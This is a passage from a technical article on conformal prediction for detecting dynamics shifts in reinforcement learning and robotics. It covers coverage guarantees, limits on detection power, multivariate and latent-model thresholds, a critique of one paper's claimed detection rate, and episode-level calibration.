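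The proof doesn't depend on the shape of the noise or the quality of the model. A bad model gets the same coverage, but with a wider region. If the cart's model predicted every velocity 0.20 too low, the radius with plenty of calibration data would be about 0.35 instead of 0.19, and the interval would still contain 90% of next velocities.

### Coverage on average and coverage in hand

The guarantee is for marginal coverage, which is averaged over the calibration sets the manufacturer could have drawn and over the states and actions that occur. But the manufacturer draws one calibration set and ships one radius. The coverage of that radius, averaged only over states and actions, is called calibration-conditional coverage.

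Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates (2024), in *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction*, give its exact distribution for independent data. A score's rank stays the same if each score is replaced by the fraction of the population below it, and these fractions are uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. The coverage of the shipped radius is then simply the $k$-th smallest of $n$ uniform random numbers. It has a Beta distribution:

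$$\text{coverage given the calibration set} \sim \mathrm{Beta}(k,\; n+1-k).$$

For the 99 drives, coverage follows a Beta(90, 10) distribution, with a mean of 90% and a standard deviation of 3 percentage points. Nearly half of calibration sets this size give coverage below 90%, and about 6% give less than 85%. A calibration set ten times as large would cut the standard deviation to about one point.

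Coverage measured on fresh data varies even more, because the test sample is also random. With 99 calibration transitions and 100 test transitions, the measured coverage has a standard deviation of 4.2 percentage points, so a measurement of 84% would be weak evidence of a mistake.

To be fairly sure that the shipped radius covers 90%, the manufacturer can choose a larger one. Vovk's simple recipe for this relies on a crude bound that requires at least 150 calibration transitions for 95% confidence in 90% coverage. His more precise version uses the binomial distribution and works with 99 transitions. Taking the 95th smallest error instead of the 90th then gives at least 90% coverage for about 97% of calibration sets. These results assume independent transitions, while the marginal guarantee requires only exchangeability.

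Even a perfectly chosen radius can hide large differences between states. Vovk's example is a predictor with an error rate of 5% that is wrong for 10% of men and 0% of women. On the cart, a constant radius of 0.193 covers 90% of all next velocities when nine steps in ten are slow. It misses about 5% of slow steps and 52% of fast ones:

$$0.9 \times 0.054 + 0.1 \times 0.520 \approx 0.10.$$

An alarm based on this interval would go off for a healthy cart whenever it drove fast for a while. On slow steps the interval is wider than it needs to be, so the alarm would detect the worn bearing on 72% of steps instead of 80%. More calibration data wouldn't help, since 0.193 is already the exact radius for 90% marginal coverage.

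### Why no method can promise coverage at every state

Conditional coverage means 90% coverage at each state and action separately. An interval of 1.645 standard deviations achieves this on the cart, but only because the manufacturer knew the true noise. Vovk, adapting earlier work by Lei and Wasserman, proved that when states are continuous, no method can guarantee conditional coverage for every possible distribution and still give useful regions. Foygel Barber and colleagues (2019) likewise conclude in *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* that any method with this guarantee must produce intervals of infinite expected length.

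The proof in Angelopoulos and colleagues assumes that a method guarantees 90% conditional coverage for every cart, then compares the ordinary cart with a rigged one. The rigged cart behaves like the ordinary one, except that with a tiny probability $\varepsilon$ a transition starts at exactly one chosen velocity and push and ends at a chosen next velocity $y$. Any $y$ is allowed, however absurd.

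Because velocity is continuous, the ordinary cart has zero probability of hitting exactly this combination. On the rigged cart, $y$ is therefore the only outcome that follows it, and the method must include $y$ in its region there with probability at least 90%. But a calibration set of $n$ transitions reveals the rigging with probability at most $n\varepsilon$, and otherwise looks just like data from the ordinary cart. The method must then include $y$ for the ordinary cart too, with probability at least $0.9 - n\varepsilon$. Since $\varepsilon$ can be arbitrarily small and $y$ can be any number, the region must contain each possible velocity with probability at least 90%.

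A method could do equally well by ignoring the data and returning all real numbers 90% of the time and an empty set otherwise. The result also applies to well-behaved carts, because the method's guarantee must also hold for a rigged version of each one. The result still allows an interval that happens to be right everywhere, and it no longer applies once we make assumptions about the noise. Vovk mentions a linear model with normal noise as a case where useful conditional guarantees exist.

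The simplest way around the result is to require coverage over groups of states instead of at single states. The manufacturer divides the calibration transitions into slow and fast ones and computes a separate radius for each group. Each group has at least 90% coverage because the same rank argument applies within it. With plenty of data, the radii approach the correct values of 0.16 and 0.49.

Calibrating each group separately leaves fewer transitions for each. A finite 90% interval needs at least nine transitions from its group, but in about one calibration set in three, fewer than nine of the 99 transitions are fast, so the fast interval is infinite. If there are ten fast transitions, the radius is the largest of their errors, and its coverage has a standard deviation of 8 percentage points.

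*PAC-style Bounds on the Conditional Validity of Conformal Predictors* (2026) lists this among several ways round the impossibility. The paper also describes a more general condition,

$$\mathbb{E}\bigl[h(X)\,(\mathbf 1\{Y \in C(X)\} - (1-\alpha))\bigr] = 0,$$

where $X$ is the state and action, $Y$ the next state, $C(X)$ the region and $h$ a weight function. If $h$ is always 1, this is marginal coverage. If $h$ is 1 for fast steps and 0 for slow ones, it is coverage on fast steps. The more functions $h$ the condition has to hold for, the closer it comes to conditional coverage. Relaxing the target doesn't make the problem easy, though, and *Conditional predictive inference with $L^k$-coverage control* (2025) points to difficulties that persist under weaker requirements.

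### Conformalized quantile regression

A constant radius ignores what a quantile network can learn about the noise. Romano, Patterson and Candès (2019), in *Conformalized Quantile Regression*, combine the two methods. The network first predicts a lower quantile $\hat l(s,a)$ and an upper quantile $\hat u(s,a)$. The nonconformity score is the signed distance from the observed next state to this interval:

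$$S = \max\{\hat l(s,a) - s',\; s' - \hat u(s,a)\}.$$

The score is positive outside the interval and negative inside it. As before, $\hat q$ is the $k$-th smallest calibration score, and the corrected interval runs from $\hat l - \hat q$ to $\hat u + \hat q$. If the network's intervals are too narrow, $\hat q$ is positive and widens them, and if they are too wide, it is negative and shrinks them. *Conformal Quantitative Predictive Monitoring of STL Requirements for Stochastic Processes* (2022) uses this method to predict how well a random system will meet a formal requirement.

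The network trained with the rounded loss at $\kappa = 1$ is a test case for conformal calibration because its 90% intervals are too narrow. The table compares four intervals on the healthy cart, assuming unlimited calibration data.

| Interval | Half-width, slow | Half-width, fast | Exceedances, slow | Exceedances, fast | Exceedances, overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant radius | 0.19 | 0.19 | 5% | 52% | 10% |
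| Quantile network alone | 0.11 | 0.34 | 25% | 25% | 25% |
| Network with an added correction (CQR) | 0.17 | 0.40 | 9% | 19% | 10% |
| Network with a multiplied correction | 0.16 | 0.49 | 10% | 10% | 10% |

Conformalized quantile regression (CQR) restores overall coverage and removes most of the gap in coverage between slow and fast steps. Some gap remains because CQR adds the same 0.055 to each side of the interval at every speed, while the network's error grew with the noise.

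The last row uses a different score, the prediction error divided by the network's own estimate of the error's scale. Calibrating with this score multiplies every interval's width by 1.44, which is exactly the right correction here because the network made all its intervals too narrow by the same factor. If it had made them all too narrow by the same amount, the right correction would have been to add a constant.

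Neither correction can fix an error that varies from state to state in some other way. For example, if the network has learned the wrong noise for icy corners, and icy corners are rare in the calibration set, they barely affect $\hat q$. The corrections also can't make up for a missing input. If an RIQN doesn't receive the action, its intervals suit the old policy's actions, and calibrating on data from that policy keeps them that way.

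Crossed quantiles don't break the marginal guarantee, but they can make the corrected interval empty. This happens when the lower quantile exceeds the upper one by more than $2\hat q$, and every observation then counts as an exceedance.

### Regions for whole state vectors

So far the state has been a single number. Ant's state has 28 features. If each had its own 95% interval and the errors were independent, at least one feature would fall outside its interval on $1 - 0.95^{28} = 76\%$ of steps where the dynamics had not changed.

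The Bonferroni correction divides the permitted error rate among the features. For 95% joint coverage, each of the 28 intervals gets an error rate of $0.05/28$, or about 0.18%. The probability that at least one interval misses is at most the sum of the individual probabilities, so the joint guarantee holds whether or not the errors are independent. With normal noise, the half-width of each interval grows from 1.96 to 3.12 standard deviations.

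This correction gives close to the best possible box when the features are independent, but the box is too wide when they move together. If all 28 errors rose and fell in step, intervals of ±1.96 standard deviations would already give 95% joint coverage. The correction also needs a lot of calibration data, because a conformal interval with an error rate of 0.18% is infinite with fewer than 559 calibration transitions.

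A better way to get a box is to reduce the whole vector to one score, the largest scaled error:

$$S = \max_j \frac{|s'_j - \hat f_j(s,a)|}{\hat\sigma_j}.$$

Here $\hat\sigma_j$ is the typical size of the error in feature $j$, estimated from data outside the calibration set. The conformal threshold $\hat q$ for this score gives a box that extends $\hat q\,\hat\sigma_j$ to either side of the prediction in feature $j$. Without the scaling, all sides of the box would have the same length, and features with large numerical values would determine that length. The threshold is computed from the errors in all features jointly, so the box is narrower when those errors are correlated. Nineteen calibration transitions are enough for a finite 95% region.

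Ma, Kantaros and colleagues (2026), in *Conformal Reachability for Safe Control in Unknown Environments*, apply the same idea to get intervals that hold at all steps of a trajectory together. They consider adding up the error rates of the steps too conservative, so they adopt a method by Cleaveland and others that uses the largest weighted error over the trajectory as its score. An optimizer chooses the weights to make the threshold small.

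A box ignores the relationships between features. Suppose two errors have a correlation of 0.9, such as the errors in the speeds of two joints that usually swing together. An observation in which one error is 1.5 standard deviations above zero and the other 1.5 below is extremely unusual, yet it lies inside any reasonable 95% box. An ellipsoid can detect it. The score is the Mahalanobis distance,

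$$S = \sqrt{e^\top \hat\Sigma^{-1} e},$$

where $e$ is the vector of errors and $\hat\Sigma$ is an estimate of their covariance. With normal noise, the observation has a score of 6.7, compared with a threshold of about 2.4 for 95% coverage.

For 28 features, $\hat\Sigma$ has 406 distinct entries. A poor estimate makes the ellipsoid less sensitive, though calibration still ensures its coverage. An exceedance also doesn't directly show which feature caused it. The choice of shape depends on the faults the engineer expects. The following figures are for 28 independent, normally distributed errors and a joint coverage of 95%.

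| Region | Smallest calibration set for a finite region | Exceedances after a shift of 4 standard deviations in one feature | Exceedances after a shift of 1.5 standard deviations in every feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bonferroni box | 559 | 82% | 78% |
| Box from the largest scaled error | 19 | 82% | 78% |
| Ellipsoid | 19 | 57% | nearly 100% |

The box is better at detecting a broken sensor or a single worn joint, while the ellipsoid is better at detecting a change that affects the whole body, such as a heavier load.

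### Thresholds on latent dynamics models

A robot that relies on cameras would have to predict thousands of pixels to compare its predictions with images directly. Many recent systems instead use a world model, a network that compresses each observation into a short list of numbers, called the latent state, and predicts how an action changes it. Several papers set a conformal threshold on such a model, but they differ in what they score.

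UNISafe, the method in Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025), *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures*, scores the disagreement within an ensemble. Each of its $J$ networks predicts a normal distribution $p_j$ for the next latent state, and the score is

$$u = H\!\left(\frac1J\sum_{j=1}^J p_j\right) - \frac1J\sum_{j=1}^J H(p_j), \qquad H(p) = -\log\int p(z)^2\,dz.$$

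The entropy $H$ measures how spread out a distribution is. If all networks predict the same broad distribution, the two terms are equal and the score is zero. If they predict narrow distributions in different places, the mixture is much broader than its parts and the score is high. The score therefore responds to a lack of training data rather than to noise that every network has learned.

Seo and colleagues calibrate on whole trajectories because steps within a trajectory depend on each other. They reduce each trajectory to a high quantile of its step scores, then apply the conformal formula to these trajectory scores to set a threshold. This guarantees that, with a chosen probability, a new trajectory from the same distribution has no more than a chosen fraction of its steps above the threshold, so an ordinary trajectory can still have some high scores.

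The threshold feeds into a safety filter, which overrides the robot's planned action when it might lead to a known failure or to a transition the model can't predict. In a simulated driving task, the filter's safety estimate correctly identified 95% of unsafe states and 93% of safe ones. Raising the threshold by 0.3 cut the share of unsafe states correctly identified to 43%, and lowering it by 0.3 cut the share of safe states correctly identified to 85%. In a task where a robot arm pulls the middle block from a stack, the failure rate was 41% without a filter, 30% with a filter that lacked the uncertainty score, and 20% with the full filter.

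*Sensitivity Shaping for Latent Modeling* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2026) shows how such a threshold can fail even when it is calibrated correctly. The paper studies models trained only on runs without collisions. Near an obstacle, these runs contain few different steering commands, because only some are safe there, so the model's predictions come to depend very little on steering. Given a dangerous command, the model predicts a next latent state that resembles the training data, and the score stays low although the prediction is wrong.

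They prove that this can happen whenever the model's prediction changes less with the command than the real system's state does. For example, suppose the real latent state moves by at least 1 per unit change in the command, the model's prediction moves by at most 0.2, and the score rises by at most 1 per unit that the prediction moves. Suppose also that a familiar command has a score 0.2 below the threshold and a prediction error of 0.05. A command that differs from it by 0.8 raises the score by at most 0.16, so the monitor accepts it, but its prediction error is at least $0.8 - 0.16 - 0.05 = 0.59$.

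As a remedy, Yu and colleagues add a term to the training loss that penalizes the model for reacting too little to commands in well-covered regions. They tested it with three scores, each with a conformal threshold: the distance to the nearest training examples, the disagreement of an ensemble, and a score from a generative model called flow matching. Filters based on these scores kept 60%, 38% and 91% of 200 simulated drives safe with the ordinary model, and 80%, 44% and 96% with the new loss. The wide spread between scores supports their warning that calibration limits how often the monitor rejects familiar transitions but does not ensure that it rejects unfamiliar ones.

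Both methods have a more basic limitation for detecting a dynamics shift, because they score a latent state and an action before the outcome is known and never compare the prediction with that outcome. If the cart's bearing wears out, the same velocity and push produce the same score as before, and only the actual next velocity shows the fault. Seo and colleagues explicitly assume that no unknown disturbances appear during operation and call for a separate monitor to detect them.

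Ma and colleagues calibrate the error between predicted and actual states, but they use the resulting intervals to check before deployment whether a policy will stay within safe limits, not to raise alarms while it runs. *Conformal Prediction for Uncertainty-Aware Planning with Diffusion Dynamics Model* (Sun, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) trains its model on the distance between predicted and expert trajectories, but calibrates and tests on the reward that the environment returns. The resulting interval predicts the reward, so if a robot left its predicted path but still collected a typical reward, that reward would not fall outside the interval.

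## What a coverage guarantee says about detection

Conformal calibration uses only transitions from the unaltered environment, so it can limit how often a healthy cart triggers the alarm but provides no information about how often a worn cart will. Some papers nevertheless claim a guaranteed detection rate based on conformal calibration alone.

### An exceedance as a small p-value

A transition's conformal p-value is small when few calibration errors are as large as its own. *ConfHit* (2026), a paper on generative design, calls this p-value the key concept behind conformal prediction sets. An observation is an exceedance exactly when $p \le \alpha$, so an alarm on every exceedance is a statistical test of the null hypothesis that the new transition is exchangeable with the calibration transitions.

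The test has two error rates. Let $S$ be the score of the new transition and $\hat q$ the calibrated threshold, and write $P_0$ for probabilities before a shift and $P_1$ for probabilities after it. Then

$$\text{false-alarm rate} = P_0(S > \hat q) \le \alpha, \qquad \text{detection rate} = P_1(S > \hat q) \ge \;?$$

The rank argument bounds the false alarm rate but not the detection rate, which statisticians call the power of the test. After a shift, the new score may not be equally likely to take every rank, so the argument no longer applies.

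The bound on false positives is largely independent of the scoring model, as *Conformal Anomaly Detection in Python* (2026) notes, so it can't be used to tell a good score from a useless one. In *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values*, Bates, Candès and colleagues (2021) likewise give p-values that are valid for inliers, meaning points from the same distribution as the reference data. They rely on a machine-learning score, which has no guarantee, to separate outliers from inliers.

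A p-value is also not the probability that the cart is healthy. Suppose one slow cart in 100 has the worn bearing. With a 90% interval, the worn cart produces an exceedance on 80% of steps and a healthy one on 10%. Among all exceedances, the share that comes from worn carts is

$$\frac{0.01 \times 0.80}{0.01 \times 0.80 + 0.99 \times 0.10} \approx 7.5\%.$$

More than nine in ten exceedances come from healthy carts. Bates and colleagues call the expected share of inliers among the flagged points the false discovery rate. It depends on how common faults are, which the calibration data do not measure. Even a very small p-value is only evidence against exchangeability, which a faulty speedometer or a new policy can break as easily as a worn bearing.

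Stronger protection against false alarms usually means fewer detections. *Score Combining for Contrastive OOD Detection* (2025) guards against an unlucky calibration set by using a stricter p-value threshold that keeps the false-alarm rate below $\alpha$ with a chosen confidence. With 99 independent calibration transitions and a target of 5% per step, 90% confidence requires flagging at $p \le 0.02$ instead of $p \le 0.05$. On the slow cart, this lowers the per-step detection rate for the worn bearing from about 71% to about 57%.

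### Shifts that do not raise the score

The following table shows how often the slow cart's 90% interval, whose half-width is 0.16, produces an exceedance after various changes.

| Change | Exceedances per step |
|---|---|
| None | 10% |
| Worn bearing takes 0.25 off the velocity | 80% |
| Noise doubles | 41% |
| Motor heats up faster, velocity unaffected | 10% |
| Noise halves | 0.1% |
| Any of these, with an infinitely wide interval | 0% |

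Dirt in the wheels might halve the noise in the cart's motion without changing its average response to a push. This would change the transition kernel, but the exceedance rate would fall to a hundredth of its normal value. An operator who watches for more exceedances would conclude that the cart is working better than usual.

One remedy is to flag unusually small errors too. If the manufacturer splits the 10% evenly between the largest and smallest errors, the halved noise triggers the alarm on 10% of steps. This equals the false-alarm rate, so one step provides almost no evidence. Flagging only the smallest 10% of errors would raise the detection rate to 20%, but the worn bearing would then go almost unnoticed.

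Scores do fall after real changes in benchmark environments. When Mittag and colleagues enlarged every movement of Acrobot, a two-link pendulum, by a constant factor, their CUSUM detector had an AUC of 0.41. An AUC below 0.5 means that altered steps tend to score lower than unaltered ones. In a miniature version of the Atari game Breakout, they tested three ways of scoring the contrast between a forward and a backward prediction. The AUC was 0.49 when high contrasts were treated as anomalous, 0.55 when low ones were, and 0.92 when the score was the distance from the normal contrast in either direction.

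Suppose the cart's state includes the motor's temperature, but the nonconformity score uses only the velocity. A blocked fan changes how the temperature responds to a push, but not the velocity errors. The p-values therefore keep the same distribution, and the alarm still goes off at exactly its false-alarm rate, however much calibration data is used.

Mittag and colleagues tested an extreme version of this case by changing only the rewards in recorded episodes. A control detector that uses the reward reached an AUC of 0.96 at the highest severity. The other detectors do not use the reward, so their scores did not change. Delayed observations in LunarLander have a similar effect on scores computed from one state at a time, because a reading from a few steps ago is still plausible. Four such scores had AUCs between 0.50 and 0.51. The error of a forward prediction, which also depends on the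 previous state and action, reached 0.69.

A small calibration set can produce an infinitely wide interval, which has perfect coverage but never raises an alarm. With 99 calibration transitions, no p-value can be below 0.01, so an alarm with a target false-alarm rate of 0.5% is valid but never goes off. *Between Resolution Collapse and Variance Inflation* (2026) describes this problem for anomaly detectors with little data. Randomizing the p-values makes smaller ones possible, but the added noise can hide real anomalies.

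Less extreme versions are common. In their first benchmark, Mittag and colleagues set PEDM's alarm threshold to the largest score on the held-out transitions, a rule they call conservative. On the slow cart, the largest of 10,000 healthy errors would typically be near 0.39, and an interval this wide would detect the worn bearing on only about 8% of steps.

### Equal false-alarm rates, unequal detection

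Mittag and colleagues' larger comparison shows how little one can learn about a detector from its calibrated false-alarm rate. They set nearly all thresholds at the 95th percentile of scores from unaltered episodes. As intended, nearly every detector then raised an alarm on about 5% of steps in fresh unaltered episodes, but the detectors' performance on altered episodes varied enormously.

| Detector | Alarms on unaltered steps | AUC | Delay (steps) | False alarms per step at 95% detection |
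|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lyapunov divergence | 5.0% | 0.63 | 225 | 83% |
| CUSUM | 5.1% | 0.74 | 183 | 51% |
| Mahalanobis distance | 5.1% | 0.83 | 53 | 39% |
| PEDM | 4.9% | 0.92 | 12.5 | 22% |
| Forward–backward contrast | 5.0% | 0.96 | 11 | 13% |

The Lyapunov detector measures how quickly nearby stretches of a trajectory drift apart. Its alarm is as well calibrated as that of the best detector but takes about 20 times as long to go off. The last column gives the false-alarm rate at a 95% detection rate. Even the best detector in the comparison would raise a false alarm on about one unaltered step in eight. These figures are averages over anomalies that the team selected in advance.

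### Why no detector can guarantee to catch every shift

A bound on detection requires an assumption about the size or kind of the shift. To see why, fix a state, an action and a region, and compare the laws of the next state before and after the shift. Their total variation distance, TV, is the largest difference between the probabilities that they give to any set of next states. The values outside the region form one such set, so

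$$\text{detection rate} \le \text{false-alarm rate} + \mathrm{TV}.$$

For the worn bearing, TV is 0.79, so the detection rate can be at most 89% at a false-alarm rate of 10%. The interval detects 80% because half of its false alarms come from velocities that are too high, while this fault lowers velocity. An alarm only for low velocities would come very close to the limit.

If the bearing lowers the velocity by only 0.01, TV is 0.04. At the same false-alarm rate, no alarm based on a single next velocity can detect the fault on more than 14% of steps. As the shift shrinks further, the highest possible detection rate approaches the false-alarm rate. A detector guaranteed to flag 95% of transitions after every shift, however small, must therefore also flag at least 95% of transitions when nothing has changed.

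### Five autoencoders and a claimed detection rate

Prashant and colleagues claim a guarantee of this kind. They define a transition as out of distribution if its probability in deployment differs by any amount from its probability in training. They say their detector guarantees a true-positive rate of $1-\delta$ for a $\delta$ that the user picks.

The definition covers two situations. In environment-based cases, the transition function has changed, which is a dynamics shift. In state-based cases, the environment may be unchanged, but the agent is in a state that it rarely met in training or whose outcomes are very random. A healthy cart at high speed could therefore count as out of distribution. Prashant and colleagues would consider an alarm there correct, but a mechanic looking for a worn bearing would consider it a false alarm.

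The detector uses a conditional variational autoencoder, or CVAE. An autoencoder is a network with an encoder, which compresses the input into a short code, and a decoder, which approximately reconstructs the input from that code. Here the input is the next state. "Conditional" means that the encoder and decoder also receive the current state. "Variational" means that the encoder outputs a normal distribution over codes, and the decoder receives a sample from it. The anomaly score is the mean squared difference between the next state and its reconstruction.

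Prashant and colleagues train five CVAEs, each from different random starting weights, on transitions that the learned policy produces in the unaltered environment. A CVAE should reconstruct a next state well if it often followed the current state in training, and badly if it rarely did. The researchers then run the agent for another $M$ steps, collect all five reconstruction errors at each step, and sort the $5M$ errors in ascending order.

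Their Algorithm 3 works as follows for each new transition:

1. Compute the five reconstruction errors.
2. Look up the threshold, which is the error at position $\lfloor \delta \times 5M \rfloor$ in the sorted list.
3. Put every new error that is below the threshold into a set $\Gamma$.
4. Raise an alarm if $\Gamma$ is empty, that is, if none of the five errors is below the threshold.

With $\delta = 0.05$ and $M = 1{,}000$, the list has 5,000 errors, and the threshold is the 250th smallest, which is the 5th percentile of unaltered errors. An ordinary conformal detector would use the 95th percentile. With the printed threshold, a single CVAE treats a transition as normal only if its error is among the smallest 5%, so it flags about 95% of unaltered transitions.

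An alarm requires all five models to agree. An error in the lowest 5% for any one model therefore prevents the alarm, which happens on at most $5 \times 5\% = 25\%$ of unaltered transitions. The ensemble raises a false alarm on between 75% and 95% of these transitions, whatever the dependence between the models' errors. If they were independent, the rate would be $0.95^5 \approx 77\%$.

The claimed detection rate does not follow from calibration, since the calibration errors all come from the unaltered environment. It requires an extra premise, that errors after a shift are at least as large as unaltered ones:

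$$P_1(r \ge x) \ge P_0(r \ge x) \quad \text{for every } x,$$

where $r$ is a reconstruction error. Under this premise, a single CVAE does flag at least 95% of shifted transitions. But it would do so mainly because it flags almost everything.

Even if the premise holds, the ensemble's guaranteed detection rate is 75%, or 77% if the models' errors are independent, rather than 95%. Requiring the five models to agree lowers the detection rate for the same reason that it lowers the false-alarm rate. Prashant and colleagues chose five models to reduce false positives and assume that $\delta$ alone guarantees the true-positive rate. A user could restore the ensemble's 95% guarantee by setting $\delta$ to 0.01, but each CVAE would then flag 99% of unaltered transitions, and the ensemble would flag at least 95%. This agrees with the limit that total variation sets for any detector.

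The premise can also be false, because a shift that reduces the noise makes the typical prediction error smaller. An autoencoder has a further weakness, because its encoder receives the next state being tested. If the code is rich enough, the network can reconstruct even an abnormal state accurately, and Mittag and colleagues warn that expressive autoencoders sometimes do this. The conditional version also gives the decoder the current state, which may help, but the procedure does not rule the problem out.

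### A slip in the algorithm?

The low threshold could be a misprint. Papers on conformal prediction differ on whether small or large scores indicate outliers. Bates and colleagues use small scores, as do Prashant and colleagues when they introduce conformal prediction, where a label belongs to the prediction set if its score is greater than the one at position $\delta n$ in the sorted list. Large reconstruction errors are the unusual ones, so Algorithm 3 reverses the inequality, but it leaves the position at $\delta$. Changing the position to $1-\delta$ would give a standard conformal detector.

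The rest of the paper fits the printed version better. Prashant and colleagues write in their explanation of the algorithm that this threshold guarantees a true-positive rate of $1-\delta$, and they claim guaranteed detection again in the abstract. They also concede that when the true-positive rate is made high, "the false positive rate is also high", and they name lowering it as a goal for future work. If the threshold were at the 95th percentile, the false-positive rate would be at most 5% per transition, and they would have no reason to call it high.

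It is hard to tell from the paper whether the code used the printed threshold or the corrected one, but the claim fails either way. With the printed threshold, the detection rate depends on an unproved premise, and the alarm goes off on most unaltered transitions. With the corrected threshold, there is a guarantee on the false-alarm rate but not on the detection rate.

### What the experiments measured

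The detector's performance is a separate question from its guarantee. Prashant and colleagues tested the detector in four simulated environments, with 2,000 episodes in each. They left 1,000 episodes unaltered, randomly perturbed the agent's actions in 500, and randomized the physical parameters in the other 500. Some of the parameter values were extreme. For example, gravity in CartPole and Pendulum was 10 in training but ranged from 0.1 to 50 in the tests. They also used the unaltered episodes to test whether the detector recognized rarely visited or highly random states.

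The table gives the detector's AUC, followed by a slash and the best competing method's AUC. Two of the competing methods, UBOOD and MC-DC, estimate uncertainty by randomly switching off parts of a network.

| Environment | Overall | Altered parameters | Perturbed actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| LunarLander | 0.81 / 0.76 (UBOOD) | 0.71 / 0.63 (PEDM) | 0.81 / 0.73 (DEXTER) |
| Ant | 0.88 / 0.80 (PEDM) | 0.86 / 0.85 (PEDM) | 0.77 / 0.83 (DEXTER) |
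| Pendulum | 0.77 / 0.75 (UBOOD) | 0.70 / 0.70 (PEDM) | 0.77 / 0.81 (DEXTER) |
| CartPole | 0.76 / 0.73 (UBOOD) | 0.74 / 0.75 (MC-DC) | 0.76 / 0.78 (DEXTER) |

The new detector had the highest overall AUC in every environment, with values from 0.76 to 0.88. However, its overall AUC averages results on unusual states and altered dynamics, while the figures for PEDM and DEXTER cover only altered dynamics. The new detector did better on unusual states than on altered dynamics in all four environments, so the average favours it.

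The new detector still came first in every environment on altered dynamics alone, averaged over both kinds of alteration, but by less than the paper states. Prashant and colleagues report leads of at least 17% in LunarLander and 8% in CartPole. These figures match its leads over PEDM, but its leads over DEXTER were only 16% and 6%. DEXTER also did best on perturbed actions in three of the four environments. The new detector's strength was doing reasonably well on both kinds of alteration, while DEXTER was weak on altered parameters.

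The guarantee rests on the premise that shifted scores are always at least as large as unaltered ones, in the sense defined above. If the premise holds, the AUC cannot be below 0.5. UBOOD, a competing detector, had an AUC of 0.38 on Ant with altered parameters, so the premise fails for its score on a real change in the dynamics. The new detector's AUCs are all well above 0.5, which is compatible with the premise but does not establish it, because the AUC averages over thresholds and alterations.

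### Why the AUC cannot confirm a guarantee

The AUC does not depend on the alarm threshold. For a single model, it is the same whether the threshold is the 5th or the 95th percentile of unaltered errors, although the false-alarm rate is 95% in the first case and 5% in the second. The results for a single model would therefore be the same under the printed and the corrected Algorithm 3.

The AUC also doesn't determine the false alarm rate at a given detection rate. For example, two detectors can both have an AUC of 0.75. For detector A, every shift raises the score a little, and the scores are normally distributed with the same spread before and after the shift. Detector B perfectly separates half of all shifts from unchanged dynamics and can't detect the other half at all.

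| | Detector A | Detector B |
|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Detection rate at 5% false alarms | 24% | 53% |
| False-alarm rate at 95% detection | 76% | 90% |

Detector B finds more than twice as many shifts at a low false-alarm rate, but to reach 95% detection it has to flag nearly everything, including 90% of the shifts it can't distinguish from normal operation. Prashant and colleagues' lowest overall AUC, 0.76, is close to both detectors' AUCs. If their scores behaved like detector A's, detecting 95% of shifts would mean a false-alarm rate of about 74%, which is consistent with their remark about false positives.

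A test of the claimed guarantee would need a fixed $\delta$, a threshold set before the test, and separate alarm counts for unaltered transitions and for each alteration. The false-alarm count would test the calibration, and the other counts would give detection rates for those particular alterations. Prashant and colleagues' 2,000 episodes per environment would have been enough for a first check.

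## From single transitions to an alarm over an episode

Suppose the cart's manufacturer picks a 95% interval and sets an alarm to go off whenever the next state falls outside it. In an episode of 500 steps, a healthy cart triggers 500 × 0.05 = 25 false alarms on average. If the steps were independent, about one healthy episode in 140 billion would pass without an alarm.

To limit the false-alarm rate per episode, the manufacturer can apply the Bonferroni correction to the $T$ steps of an episode instead of the features of a state. The inequality behind it is called the union bound:

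$$P(\text{any false alarm in the episode}) \le T \times \alpha_{\text{step}}.$$

For a false-alarm rate of 5% per 500-step episode, the rate per step has to be 0.05/500 = 0.0001. Each step has to be exchangeable with the calibration transitions, and a conformal radius at this level is finite only if $(n+1) \times 0.0001 \ge 1$, so it needs at least 9,999 calibration transitions. In *Foresight*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) monitor simulated household tasks that last 8,557 steps on average, for which the same calculation gives 171,139 transitions.

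The stricter level also delays detection. On the slow cart, the interval would extend 0.39 to either side, the width at which it detects the worn bearing on only 8% of steps, so the alarm would take 12 steps on average. If the bearing reduced the velocity by 0.10 instead of 0.25, the alarm would take about 510 steps, which is longer than the episode.

### Calibrating the worst moment of an episode

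The manufacturer can instead treat each episode as one data point and calibrate its largest score:

1. Run $n$ episodes in the unaltered environment with a frozen model and compute the nonconformity score at every step.
2. Keep only the largest score of each episode, $M_i = \max_t S_{i,t}$.
3. Sort these maxima and take the $k$-th smallest as the threshold, with $k = \lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil$ as before.
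4. In deployment, raise an alarm the first time a score exceeds the threshold.

A new episode contains an alarm exactly when its maximum exceeds the threshold. If the $n+1$ episodes are exchangeable, the rank argument from split conformal prediction applies to their maxima, and at most a fraction $\alpha$ of healthy episodes contain a false alarm. The steps within an episode may depend on each other in any way. At $\alpha = 0.05$, 19 episodes are enough for a finite threshold, because $k = 20 \times 0.95 = 19$.

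These 19 episodes contain 9,500 transitions, so the recording time is about the same as for the union bound, but the manufacturer can make a weaker assumption. If the manufacturer took only one transition from each drive to avoid dependence between transitions, it would need 9,999 drives for the union bound.

A 5% false-alarm rate per episode requires at least nineteen calibration episodes. With exactly nineteen, the threshold is the largest of the episode maxima. The 5% is an average over calibration sets, and for about one such set in seven, the true false-alarm rate exceeds 10% per episode.

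The largest prediction error in an episode comes from its noisiest steps. Suppose 50 of the 500 steps are fast. With the plain prediction error as the score, the threshold would be about 0.98, and the worn bearing would almost never trigger an alarm at low speed. If the manufacturer first divides each error by the noise expected at that speed, the threshold becomes 0.39 for slow steps and 1.17 for fast ones. The slow threshold equals the union-bound threshold because the cart's errors are independent. When large errors cluster, fewer episodes contain one, and the calibrated threshold can be lower than the union bound's.

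Steps 2 to 4 also work with a running average or a CUSUM total in place of the raw score. For example, averaging the last ten signed errors on the slow cart gives a threshold of about 0.12, and the worn bearing triggers the alarm after about five steps instead of 12. But averaging dilutes brief disturbances. A single error of 1.00 adds only 0.10 to the average and usually wouldn't trigger the alarm, while the single-step rule would catch it at once.

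The guarantee also assumes that deployed episodes are about as long as the calibration episodes. If errors are independent and the threshold was calibrated on 500-step episodes, a customer's 2,000-step drive would raise the false-alarm rate from 5% to about 19%.

### A threshold that follows the task

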